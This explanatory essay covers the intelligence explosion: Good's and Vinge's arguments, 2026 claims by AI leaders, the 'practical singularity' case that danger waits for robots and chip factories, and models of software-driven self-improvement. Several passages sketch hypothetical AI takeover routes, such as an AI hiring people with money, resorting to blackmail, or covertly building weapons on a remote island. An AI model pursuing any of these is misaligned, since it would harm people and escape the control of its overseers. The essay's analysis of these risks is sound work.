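# The "practical singularity" and the debate over when to fear an intelligence explosion

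## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the next come faster. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was of interest mainly to a few mathematicians, science-fiction writers and theorists. In 2026 the leaders of several large AI companies began telling the public that an intelligence explosion, or something close to it, was near or under way. People who take the idea seriously still disagree about when to start worrying. One position, the "practical singularity" argument, is that an explosion would have material consequences only after other technologies, such as general-purpose robots and automated chip factories, had matured.

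### Good's argument and Vinge's dates

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Those machines could do the same, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

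Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out that condition. Good was still hopeful: he wrote in his opening sentence that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

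The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably", because a machine might design a slightly better machine that then finds the next improvement harder. The philosopher David Chalmers later named a premise that would rule this out, the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems the designer can produce. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about how large that second increase would be, and this is still the main point of dispute. Good's argument also covers only the design of machines, and the practical singularity argument starts from the fact that somebody has to build them.

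Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological enhancement. The first three depended mostly on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so he was willing to give dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, now four years away.

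Vinge kept Good's loop, in which greater-than-human intelligence speeds up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a shorter time scale. He called the event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had talked in the 1950s about accelerating technology and an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also rejected the reassurance in Good's proviso, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

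### Four terms that people run together

The word "singularity" had picked up so many meanings that Yudkowsky tried to separate them in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He found three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

People in the accelerating-change school hold that technological advances speed up further advances, so the future will bring more change than past experience suggests. The strong version holds that the curves are smooth enough to date events in advance. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used this approach to arrive at 2045, according to LessWrong's summary of the three schools. Vinge's event horizon school holds that minds smarter than human ones will make the future stranger than any gadget could. Its strong version holds that nobody can predict that future at all, since even predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's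 moves would require playing at its level. Good's school, the intelligence explosion, holds that smarter minds will build still smarter minds. The strong version adds that this process becomes self-sustaining and reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's chip trends to 2099 is predicting a future that is unpredictable according to the strong event-horizon claim. They are also assuming that the trends will stay steady, which they would not in a real intelligence explosion.

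In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity if it becomes infinite in finite time. If AI ability doubles every year, it grows exponentially but remains finite at every point in time. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (a year, then six months, then three), infinitely many doublings fit within two years. Nothing physical could follow that curve to its end, but a shrinking doubling time is what distinguishes an intelligence explosion from growth that is merely fast.

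Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. An intelligence explosion is one way of getting there, but human engineers might also reach superintelligence through steady work without one, and an explosion might stop before reaching it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, points out that smarter-than-human systems could be dangerous however they arose, but that a sudden arrival would leave less time for safeguards that depend on gradual change.

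Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. It counts as RSI whether the loop speeds up, holds steady or fades. Some writers define the term much more strictly. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reserves it for a system that "gets better at getting better" and in theory never meets diminishing returns. Nobody has yet shown an example. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term for AI systems that help train their successors, which is ordinary practice in 2026.

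### Self-improvement that stops

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a chip can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the translated program run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, an engineer can use it to compile its own source code. Yampolskiy roughly estimates that the first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second another 3%, and that the gain falls to zero after a few more rounds.

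An optimizing compiler that compiles itself becomes faster but no better at optimizing. It has the same techniques as before and has already applied them to its own code, so compiling itself again brings no further gain. People are in a similar position. GreaterWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes human progress as non-recursive improvement, because each generation inherits more knowledge and better tools but works with the same brain that people had fifty thousand years ago.

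Yudkowsky measured the difference with a number borrowed from nuclear physics, k, which is how many further improvements each improvement sets off on average. The compiler's gains of 20% and then 3% give a k of about 0.15, and if the gains kept shrinking at that ratio, they would total less than 24%. He called the case where k is below one an "intelligence fizzle". If k is slightly above one, the result is "combustion", a gradual acceleration of the kind seen in economies, which people have some chance to react to. An explosion requires k to be well above one.

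The speed of each round matters as much as the return. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first controlled chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. It ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky cautioned that uranium is no evidence about minds, but the example shows that two loops with the same return can grow at very different speeds if one takes longer to go round. For AI, the length of a round depends on things like how long it takes to train a model or build a chip.

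### Whether it has already begun

By December 2026 AI does much of the intellectual work that Good had in mind. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, reports that researchers at Anthropic, which he co-founded, produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. AI systems have also settled famous open problems in mathematics; Clark's examples include the Jacobian conjecture and several problems that Paul Erdős posed. In August, OpenAI credited its Astra model with solving or substantially advancing ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. How much all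 this speeds up AI research is harder to measure.

Some people who build these systems think the word "singularity" now applies, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity", which implies that the singularity is still ahead. He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he and his colleagues had argued over the line. In a conversation that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he said that people would recognise the foothills as such ten years later. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reported that by October he had cut his forecast for artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind,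 from three to five years to two to three.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further on a podcast in July, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026) reports that Altman recalled how he and his colleagues had only half-joked about the subject over lunch ten years earlier. It also cites his forecast from the previous year that AI would overtake human intelligence in every field by 2030. If he still believed this in July, he cannot have meant that AI had already done so, and the reported remarks do not make clear what he did mean.

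On 17 October Clark told an audience of economists and officials at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". He meant that AI had begun to raise the overall pace of scientific and technical progress, to the point where people would struggle to keep up. Besides mathematics, he cited viruses that researchers had designed with AI, largely AI-designed drugs in trials, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. Clark quoted Vinge but used a looser test. Vinge derived the acceleration from superhuman intelligence, whereas Clark starts from early signs of acceleration, which is closer to the von Neumann usage that Vinge thought had missed the essential part.

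Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney responded to Altman's remark in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They hold him to Vinge's definition, which they say requires a machine to improve itself repeatedly and to exceed human intelligence. They find that current AI does neither. A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change while people use it, and a better model requires a new training run with human-curated data, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. They also argue that machines and people can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They grant that the systems are remarkable and that models already generate training data and write code used to improve AI systems, but they argue that a human still starts each round of improvement.

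Much of this dispute is about what "singularity" means. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* defines it as the moment when AI produces better results than people can. The claim that it has been reached is easy to defend under that definition, and the expert in the article thought Altman might be right. It had not been reached under Vinge's definition, as the companies' own statements also suggest. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic wrote in the summer of 2026 that RSI systems did not yet exist. Axios described humans as still choosing the research goals, checking the results and overseeing the computing infrastructure. Both sides therefore accept that AI helps to build AI and that people are still involved.

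Two of the Sydney arguments are weaker than they look, though. A model with frozen weights can still fit Good's description if it helps to build its successor, because Good's machine had to design a better machine and never had to alter itself. Good's argument also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, since he defined ultraintelligence in terms of separate intellectual activities. The activity that matters most for the feedback loop is AI research, and one can ask whether machines outperform people at it without settling what intelligence is.

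The factual disagreement is about what happens next. Clark expects the pace of science as a whole to rise within years, while Riemer and Peter treat the human-initiated training run as part of what the technology is and give no reason to expect that it will go away. Relevant evidence includes how much of the research people still do, whether that share is falling, and whether the models improve faster as it falls. Even if Clark is right about the laboratories, the rest of the world may change more slowly. Axios cautioned that a rapid explosion inside the companies could take far longer to change daily life, because firms would have to redesign how they work and governments would have to build expertise.

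## The argument that the danger waits for other technologies

The practical singularity argument starts from this gap between what happens inside the AI companies and what happens everywhere else. The phrase "practical singularity" has no recognised author or settled definition. It refers to the point at which the other technologies are mature enough for an intelligence explosion to have material consequences. People who accept this argument look for danger in the progress of robots, chip factories and power stations, and worry less about what an AI model can do on a screen.

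### Who has made the case

Early in 2026, the economist Noah Smith made nearly all of this argument without using the phrase "practical singularity". In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, an essay in his newsletter Noahpinion, he argued that an AI would need to control a fully automated production chain before it could do away with humanity and carry on by itself. The chain would include mining and refining minerals, fabricating chips, building data centres and manufacturing robots. An AI that ran all of it would control its own reproduction, as humans control theirs, and would no longer depend on people. Smith thought this worth worrying about but "not immediate", because robots were still rudimentary and AI would need people to act for it in the physical world for years. It also lacked some software, such as long memory, that it would need to survive alone.

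Smith doesn't draw the full conclusion, though. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) wrote that he was not very afraid that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but a couple of months later he was kept up at night by engineered viruses, which don't require a robot army. He has more consistently thought that people in the technology industry overrate intelligence. In a Noahpinion essay from the summer of 2026, he wrote that machines smarter than people had certainly arrived but most people still lived much as before, and he called intelligence one production factor among many. By November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubted that how soon recursive self-improvement would arrive was the right thing to argue about.

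The journalist Timothy B. Lee had made a similar argument in about 2023. In passages that readers quote in the comments of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he wrote that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources. He added that few if any robots had the dexterity to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers, so an AI that got rid of people would lose the workers who keep it running.

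In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), the programmer George Hotz (geohot) wrote more bluntly, "You cannot take over the world with tokens." Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model produces. He used to expect a sudden takeoff but changed his mind when he began shipping a hardware product about as complicated as a phone.

An older list of missing technologies now looks less convincing. In June 2023, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* put the threat level at "minimal", partly because "computing and energy capacity are practical barriers". It named quantum computing and nuclear fusion as technologies that a singularity-style AI might need and that were still years away. AI has since disproved the Jacobian conjecture without either. This is far from a singularity, but it is a reason to be careful about calling any technology necessary for one.

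### Four premises

The reasoning of these writers fits into four premises:

1. An intelligence explosion matters only if it gives AI power over material things.
2. That power requires capable robots, chip factories, abundant energy and perhaps automated laboratories.
3. These technologies are immature, and AI cannot mature them quickly from inside a data centre.
4. People will see the technologies progress in time to respond.

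The conclusion is that strong fear of an explosion is premature until the technologies mature.

The premise about material power requires explaining what a machine can accomplish and how that becomes power over people who may oppose it, a step that many warnings skip. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects to a comparison that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in a 2015 radio interview. Bostrom said that intelligence gives people their power over other animals, such as gorillas, so machines that exceed human intelligence could be very powerful relative to people. Brock replies that the comparison illustrates helplessness without showing which capacities would produce it. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) goes further and asks whether an explosion has happened at all if nobody inside or outside it experiences one.

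How much this premise excludes depends on what "material" means. If the word covers anything that people outside the data centre would feel, nearly everyone can accept the premise, but it excludes very little, since people would also feel the effects of a hacked bank or a failed power grid. If the word covers only machines moving matter, the premise excludes more but is probably false. Smith himself points out that almost all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, which an AI could disable without a robot.

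Smith's production chain explains why robots and chip factories are on the list, and both consume energy. Laboratories are on it because new facts about drugs or materials mostly come from experiments, which people or machines have to run. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, observes that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster and better but "doesn't produce new facts".

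Most of the disagreement is about whether AI could bring these technologies to maturity quickly. Geohot thinks humans are not what slows most physical work. A chip takes three months to make in a factory where people are barely involved, and cheap shipping from China takes three weeks regardless of the customer's intelligence. Some of the necessary knowledge is also missing from anything an AI could read. Smith's example is Zeiss, a German company whose mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss could write down how the company makes them, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread across its employees. Smith thinks AI could eventually learn such skills from cameras and sensors in a factory, but someone would have to install them, and many of the AI's experiments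 would fail.

In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee gives less than a 10% chance that AI could do without people within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He learned from years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots that physical projects need a lot of capital and take longer than people expect. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticizes most accounts of an intelligence explosion for having superintelligent AI "solve robotics" without specifying what it would need to solve.

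In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, sketched how superintelligent systems might build a robot economy. He imagined them converting car factories to make robots, much as governments converted civilian factories to make arms in wartime. Today's best robots, with a data centre controlling their movements, would do the welding and assembly. Unskilled workers could fill in at first, with AI coaching them by phone. He expects a robot economy within months.

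A project could absorb several of the fixed delays geohot lists, such as three months for a chip or three weeks for a boat, and still finish in a year or two. Lee's fifty-year timeline therefore has to rest on the other obstacles: capital, permits, unreliable parts and a long run of unforeseen problems. Kokotajlo's timeline of months requires factory owners, workers and governments to cooperate almost at once.

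Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds that hardly anyone has tried to estimate how long AI workers would take to develop other technologies. The research group proposes picking one technology, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control, and then estimating the development time. The only public example it knows of is by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build. He found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks. His estimate assumes the robots already exist, so it is evidence about energy but not about how soon robots will be ready.

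The argument assumes that people will see the danger coming, mostly because chip factories and robot armies are too large to hide easily. One of Lee's readers at Understanding AI suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, arguing that inspectors could detect dexterity more easily than a wireless connection. Visible signs would help only if people acted on them, and it is unclear how early they would appear.

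### No explosion yet, or no danger yet

The conclusion can mean that no intelligence explosion can happen until the enabling technologies mature (the growth reading). It can also mean that an explosion could happen in today's world but would not be dangerous until those technologies mature (the power reading).

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists three claims that believers in near superintelligence tend to hold together: AI will automate most AI research within a few years and dramatically speed it up, superintelligence will follow quickly, and it will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. People who adopt the growth reading reject the runaway speed-up in research, while those who adopt the power reading can accept the first two claims and reject only the quick transformation. Epoch AI divides the debate at nearly the same place. It considers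 very rapid improvement after the automation of AI research "quite plausible" and regards the step from there to new physical technologies as the neglected half of the debate.

The two readings lean on different premises:

| Premise | Growth reading | Power reading |
|---|---|---|
| An explosion matters only through material power | Not needed | Needed |
| Material power requires robots, chip factories and energy | Not needed, but self-improvement must require them | Needed |
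| AI cannot mature these technologies quickly | Needed for AI before an explosion | Needed even for a superintelligence |
| People will see progress in time | Needed | Needed |

The growth reading therefore requires that the self-improvement loop pass through the physical world, a claim that none of the four premises contains. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that a feedback loop reaches a mathematical singularity only if its rounds take a finite total time and its gains add up without limit. If every round needs a newly made chip and none can take less than geohot's three months, a hundred rounds take at least twenty-five years and infinitely many take forever, so there is no singularity.

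This result is weaker than it looks. A loop that began with two-year rounds could still become eight times faster before it hit the three-month floor. If each round at the floor doubled the AI's ability, a year would bring a sixteenfold gain. A need for chips also doesn't imply a need for automated chip factories. 80,000 Hours estimates in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that production of AI chips already doubles roughly every year, with people running the factories. The growth reading rules out an explosion only if chips are both indispensable and slow to improve for the whole period in which people are told not to worry.

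Somebody who finds this too much to defend may switch to the power reading, and many do seem to slide from one reading to the other, but switching weakens the argument. Under the growth reading, the AI that fails to mature robots and factories is roughly the present kind, so its failures so far are some evidence for the argument. Under the power reading, a superintelligence already exists and is free to work on them. Lee's experience with delivery robots is evidence of how fast human engineers improve robots, but much weaker evidence of how fast a superintelligence would. If a superintelligence improved them faster, the warning period might also be shorter.

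### Three imagined cases

On the growth reading, an intelligence explosion could not produce a superintelligence that runs in today's data centres, with no robots to control and no new chips on the way. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that one could, because AI systems that cannot walk around an office or make coffee can still do AI research on a computer. Aschenbrenner pictured automated researchers working on better algorithms day and night, outnumbering the human researchers at a leading laboratory by more than 100,000 to one. 80,000 Hours also thinks an explosion could take months and arrive in a world that otherwise looks like today's. If they are right about software, the growth reading is false. Even if they are wrong, human engineers might still build the same superintelligence slowly.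 The growth reading would offer no protection from it, because it concerns only how the system came about.

The power reading is more convincing here, at least while the machine stays sealed off. A superintelligence that can only think has no effect on anyone, and people can cut its electricity. But companies run AI to use its output. Once customers follow its advice and run its code, and engineers build what it designs, the superintelligence acts on the world through them, so its lack of robots matters less than who follows its instructions.

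Robots could become able to mine, weld, deliver and repair even if the AI that controls them never gets better at AI research. Neither reading predicts an intelligence explosion in that case, because mature technologies are supposed to be necessary for the danger, and nobody has said they are sufficient. The world could still change a great deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a material economy that extracts its own materials, assembles its own robots and builds its own factories, power plants and chips. This industrial explosion, meaning accelerating growth of physical production, might need only competent AI. Smith expects robots and data centres to bring something like another industrial revolution, and says this has very little to do with whether AI outthinks people.

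If robots mature before AI self-improvement takes off, the intelligence explosion will arrive in a world ready to carry out whatever it produces, leaving no time to respond. The research organisation Forethought expects the opposite order, arguing in *The Industrial Explosion* that the industrial explosion will start after the intelligence explosion and at first proceed more slowly. Waiting for mature robots before worrying is safest if the robots come first and someone is ready to act when they arrive, and least safe if a superintelligence is already working on them.

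An AI that pays people is the hardest case for the power reading. One of Lee's readers observed that anyone can earn money in a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit, and saw no reason why an AI couldn't do the same. A law against AI spending money would face enormous economic pressure, and an AI could resort to blackmail. Another reader noted that Amazon warehouse workers already pick and pack items at a machine's direction.

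Lee answered an ambitious version of this idea, in which an AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers, and wants enough weapons to overpower civilisation. A large factory needs a permit in most of the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would figure out what they were making, and some would report it. If the AI chose an uninhabited island, it would have to build ports and airports first, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce small arms, but not the heavy weapons that a global war requires. Lee granted that a superintelligence might think of something he could not.

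His answer is persuasive about a robot army. It applies less to aims that need fewer people or look more innocent, such as swaying an election or buying up companies, and Lee accepted that AI might affect politics unpredictably. It also makes the conclusion depend on human vigilance rather than on the immaturity of robots. In Lee's story, people do the work for the AI, and suspicious officials and workers stop it. That vigilance could fail while robots were still clumsy.

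The growth reading holds up fairly well in this case. An AI that hired people to make chips would still face the three-month wait and compete with everyone else for the same factories. It might increase the supply of chips by paying for them, as AI companies already do, without making each round of the loop much shorter.

### Whether one technology can stand in for another

An AI would need every part of Smith's production chain at once. An AI with excellent robots but no chip factories would run out of working chips, and one with chip factories but no mines would run out of materials. An AI could not dispense with humanity and survive until the slowest of these technologies was ready. This is the strongest version of the argument, and it fits Lee's long forecast, which was about AI that no longer needs humans.

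Where full independence isn't needed, other things can substitute for advanced robots, most importantly human labour. In the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion, people do the physical work under AI direction, without advanced robots. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, this stage could in principle start quite quickly, though regulation and people's ability to adapt would slow it down. It would enlarge the physical economy by a moderate factor before reaching the limits of human efficiency. The demand for more labour would then drive the development of robots, which people would help to build.

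If Binder's estimate is roughly right, robots could in turn bring abundant energy, so the two need not mature separately. New power plants and chip factories would allow more and larger AI models, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts would feed back into the intelligence explosion. Better algorithms might also reduce the need for new chips by getting more out of existing ones. Replacing the chip factories altogether is much harder, because although people can do the work of robots on an assembly line, adding workers won't produce mirrors polished as well as Zeiss's unless those workers have the skill.

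## How self-improvement could accelerate with software alone

The growth reading rules out an intelligence explosion until robots, chip factories and energy have matured. That reading is wrong if AI can keep speeding up its own improvement on existing chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that this may be possible. They point out that better software could make AI systems far more capable on the hardware they already have, while sceptics often focus on whether AI could build better chips fast enough to drive very rapid progress. Software here includes the design of the neural network, the training method, the data and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. A software intelligence explosion is one sustained by such improvements alone,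 on a fixed stock of chips.

An early version of this idea appears in one of Yudkowsky's 2013 scenarios, in which an AI reinvests its gains quickly, "without the need to build new chip factories first". That AI could also buy or steal time on other people's computers, so it did not depend on software alone. Recent versions assume a fixed number of chips.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI does the work of the researchers and engineers at an AI company. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of semiconductor firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories makes better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of building and running more chip factories, including mining the raw materials.

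| Loop | Enabling technologies it needs | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | None beyond existing data centres | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip factories, which people can run | Many months to refit factories and make the new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Robots, automated chip factories and energy | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

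The percentages are Forethought's rough judgements and don't account for regulation, conflict or other human obstacles. The loop with the longest delays has the best odds because doubling the number of robots roughly doubles how many more they can build, while good ideas may not increase in proportion to the number of researchers.

Forethought expects the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can watch their own staff do it and generate their own training data. Chip research is harder to automate because it requires physical experiments, and because specialists outside the AI companies pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice. Each loop would keep running as the next one joined it. The software loop might be enough to cause an explosion by itself. If not, software and chip technology together might produce what Forethought calls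 an AI-technology explosion, and if those two were also too weak, all three loops might produce a full-stack explosion. Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology added and 90% with all three.

Only the full-stack explosion requires robots and automated factories. An AI-technology explosion needs chip factories, but they could be like today's, with human workers. The growth reading is therefore right only if software and chip technology together are too weak to drive an explosion. The chance of that is about one in four on Forethought's numbers.

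Forethought finds it fairly plausible that progress will continue at about its 2020–2024 pace until AI and robots have expanded industry, and only then become extremely fast. This is close to what a believer in the growth reading would predict. In another such scenario, a software explosion quickly raises efficiency about a thousandfold and then stalls, and further gains have to wait for better chips and more factories. In the fastest scenario, software improves at least a millionfold over some months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips.

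### The condition for acceleration

A simple model shows when the software loop accelerates. Let S be the level of software, measured by how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing. Suppose AI already does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort is proportional to S.

That workforce could match about 20 million human researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides the roughly ten trillion tokens that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that a model uses on a research task that would take a person a working day. Allowing for error, it gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more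 computing power to run than today's models.

A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because new ideas become harder to find. The returns to research are measured by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, the total effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

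In symbols, S is proportional to Cʳ, where C is cumulative effort. The percentage growth rate of S is then r times that of C. Since the workforce adds to C at a rate proportional to S, C's growth rate is proportional to S/C. Replacing C with S^(1/r), to which it is proportional, gives:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and growth stays exponential. If r is below 1, each gain is harder to achieve than the last, and growth slows.

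Suppose the first doubling takes one year. Each later doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the workforce doing it is twice as large. With r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so five doublings, a 32-fold gain, take about 2.8 years. With r = 1, they take five years. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so five take 31 years. For any r above 1, the model reaches a mathematical singularity, which for r = 2 comes after about 3.4 years.

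The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not its initial speed. If full automation made the first doubling take a week, five doublings would take only 31 weeks even with r = 0.5. And r cannot stay above 1 for ever, since software will eventually approach physical limits. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which many sceptics consider the real bottleneck.

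### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from history by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates and adds a new one. The lowest estimate, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, comes from chess programs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers several fields of AI and measures each field's research workforce by the number of people who had published papers in it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from computer vision and adjusts for other kinds of software progress.

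| What the estimate rests on | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Mainly the computing needed to run language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Training of language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

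Four of the five central estimates are above 1, the threshold for acceleration, but only the range for training language models is entirely above it. Ho and Whitfill think the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve them.

Tadepalli's calculation shows how uncertain the data are. Staff at leading AI laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. For efficiency, he pools four estimates and gets about 2.5-fold a year, which puts r just above 1. His preferred measure is the price of running freely downloadable models at a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, which implies a 3.2-fold gain a year after allowing for better chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 depended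 on using the innovations at large scale. The rest amounted to only about 2.6-fold over the whole period. Using the price measure alone would make r about 1.4, while using only the gains that do not depend on scale would make it about 0.1.

That gap matters for an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power and software improved together in the historical data, so estimates of r may credit software with gains that also needed more computing power. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. They also say r might be higher than estimated, because most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run and treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, although no number of mediocre scientists may be able to replace one genius.

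The simple model also starts from an AI that already does all the research. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, drops that assumption and divides software progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much of that work it does per unit of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the fixed stock of chips runs the same number of automated workers, who are spread over more tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

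Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold, though real research may not resemble METR's tasks.

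He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. In 49% of them, both returns exceeded 1. He cautions that this figure is the share of input combinations that produce an explosion, not the probability of one. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. A better measurement of efficiency growth could therefore settle much of the uncertainty within this model.

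### How large and how fast

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's averages held after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks. They assume the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace, and find that each further doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Within about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

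In the averages they use, doubling the research workforce makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which is generous. In Tadepalli's model, doubling the workforce at most doubles the pace, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. Under that limit, with the same r of about 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion still holds, but small changes in the assumptions move the date by months.

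How far an intelligence explosion could go depends on how much software can improve. Forethought estimates that training could become about a trillion times more efficient, a gain of twelve orders of magnitude. It assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take about 100,000 times as much computing to train as a human brain uses to learn. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore provide five of the twelve orders of magnitude, and the other seven are a guess at how far software could surpass it. If past patterns held, the full gain would produce about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

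The guess about how far efficiency could rise beyond the brain is weak evidence. Davidson and Houlden interviewed various people about it for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and had others review the answers. One of them agreed, in reply to a LessWrong comment, that the real uncertainty was much wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would put more weight on very dramatic explosions.

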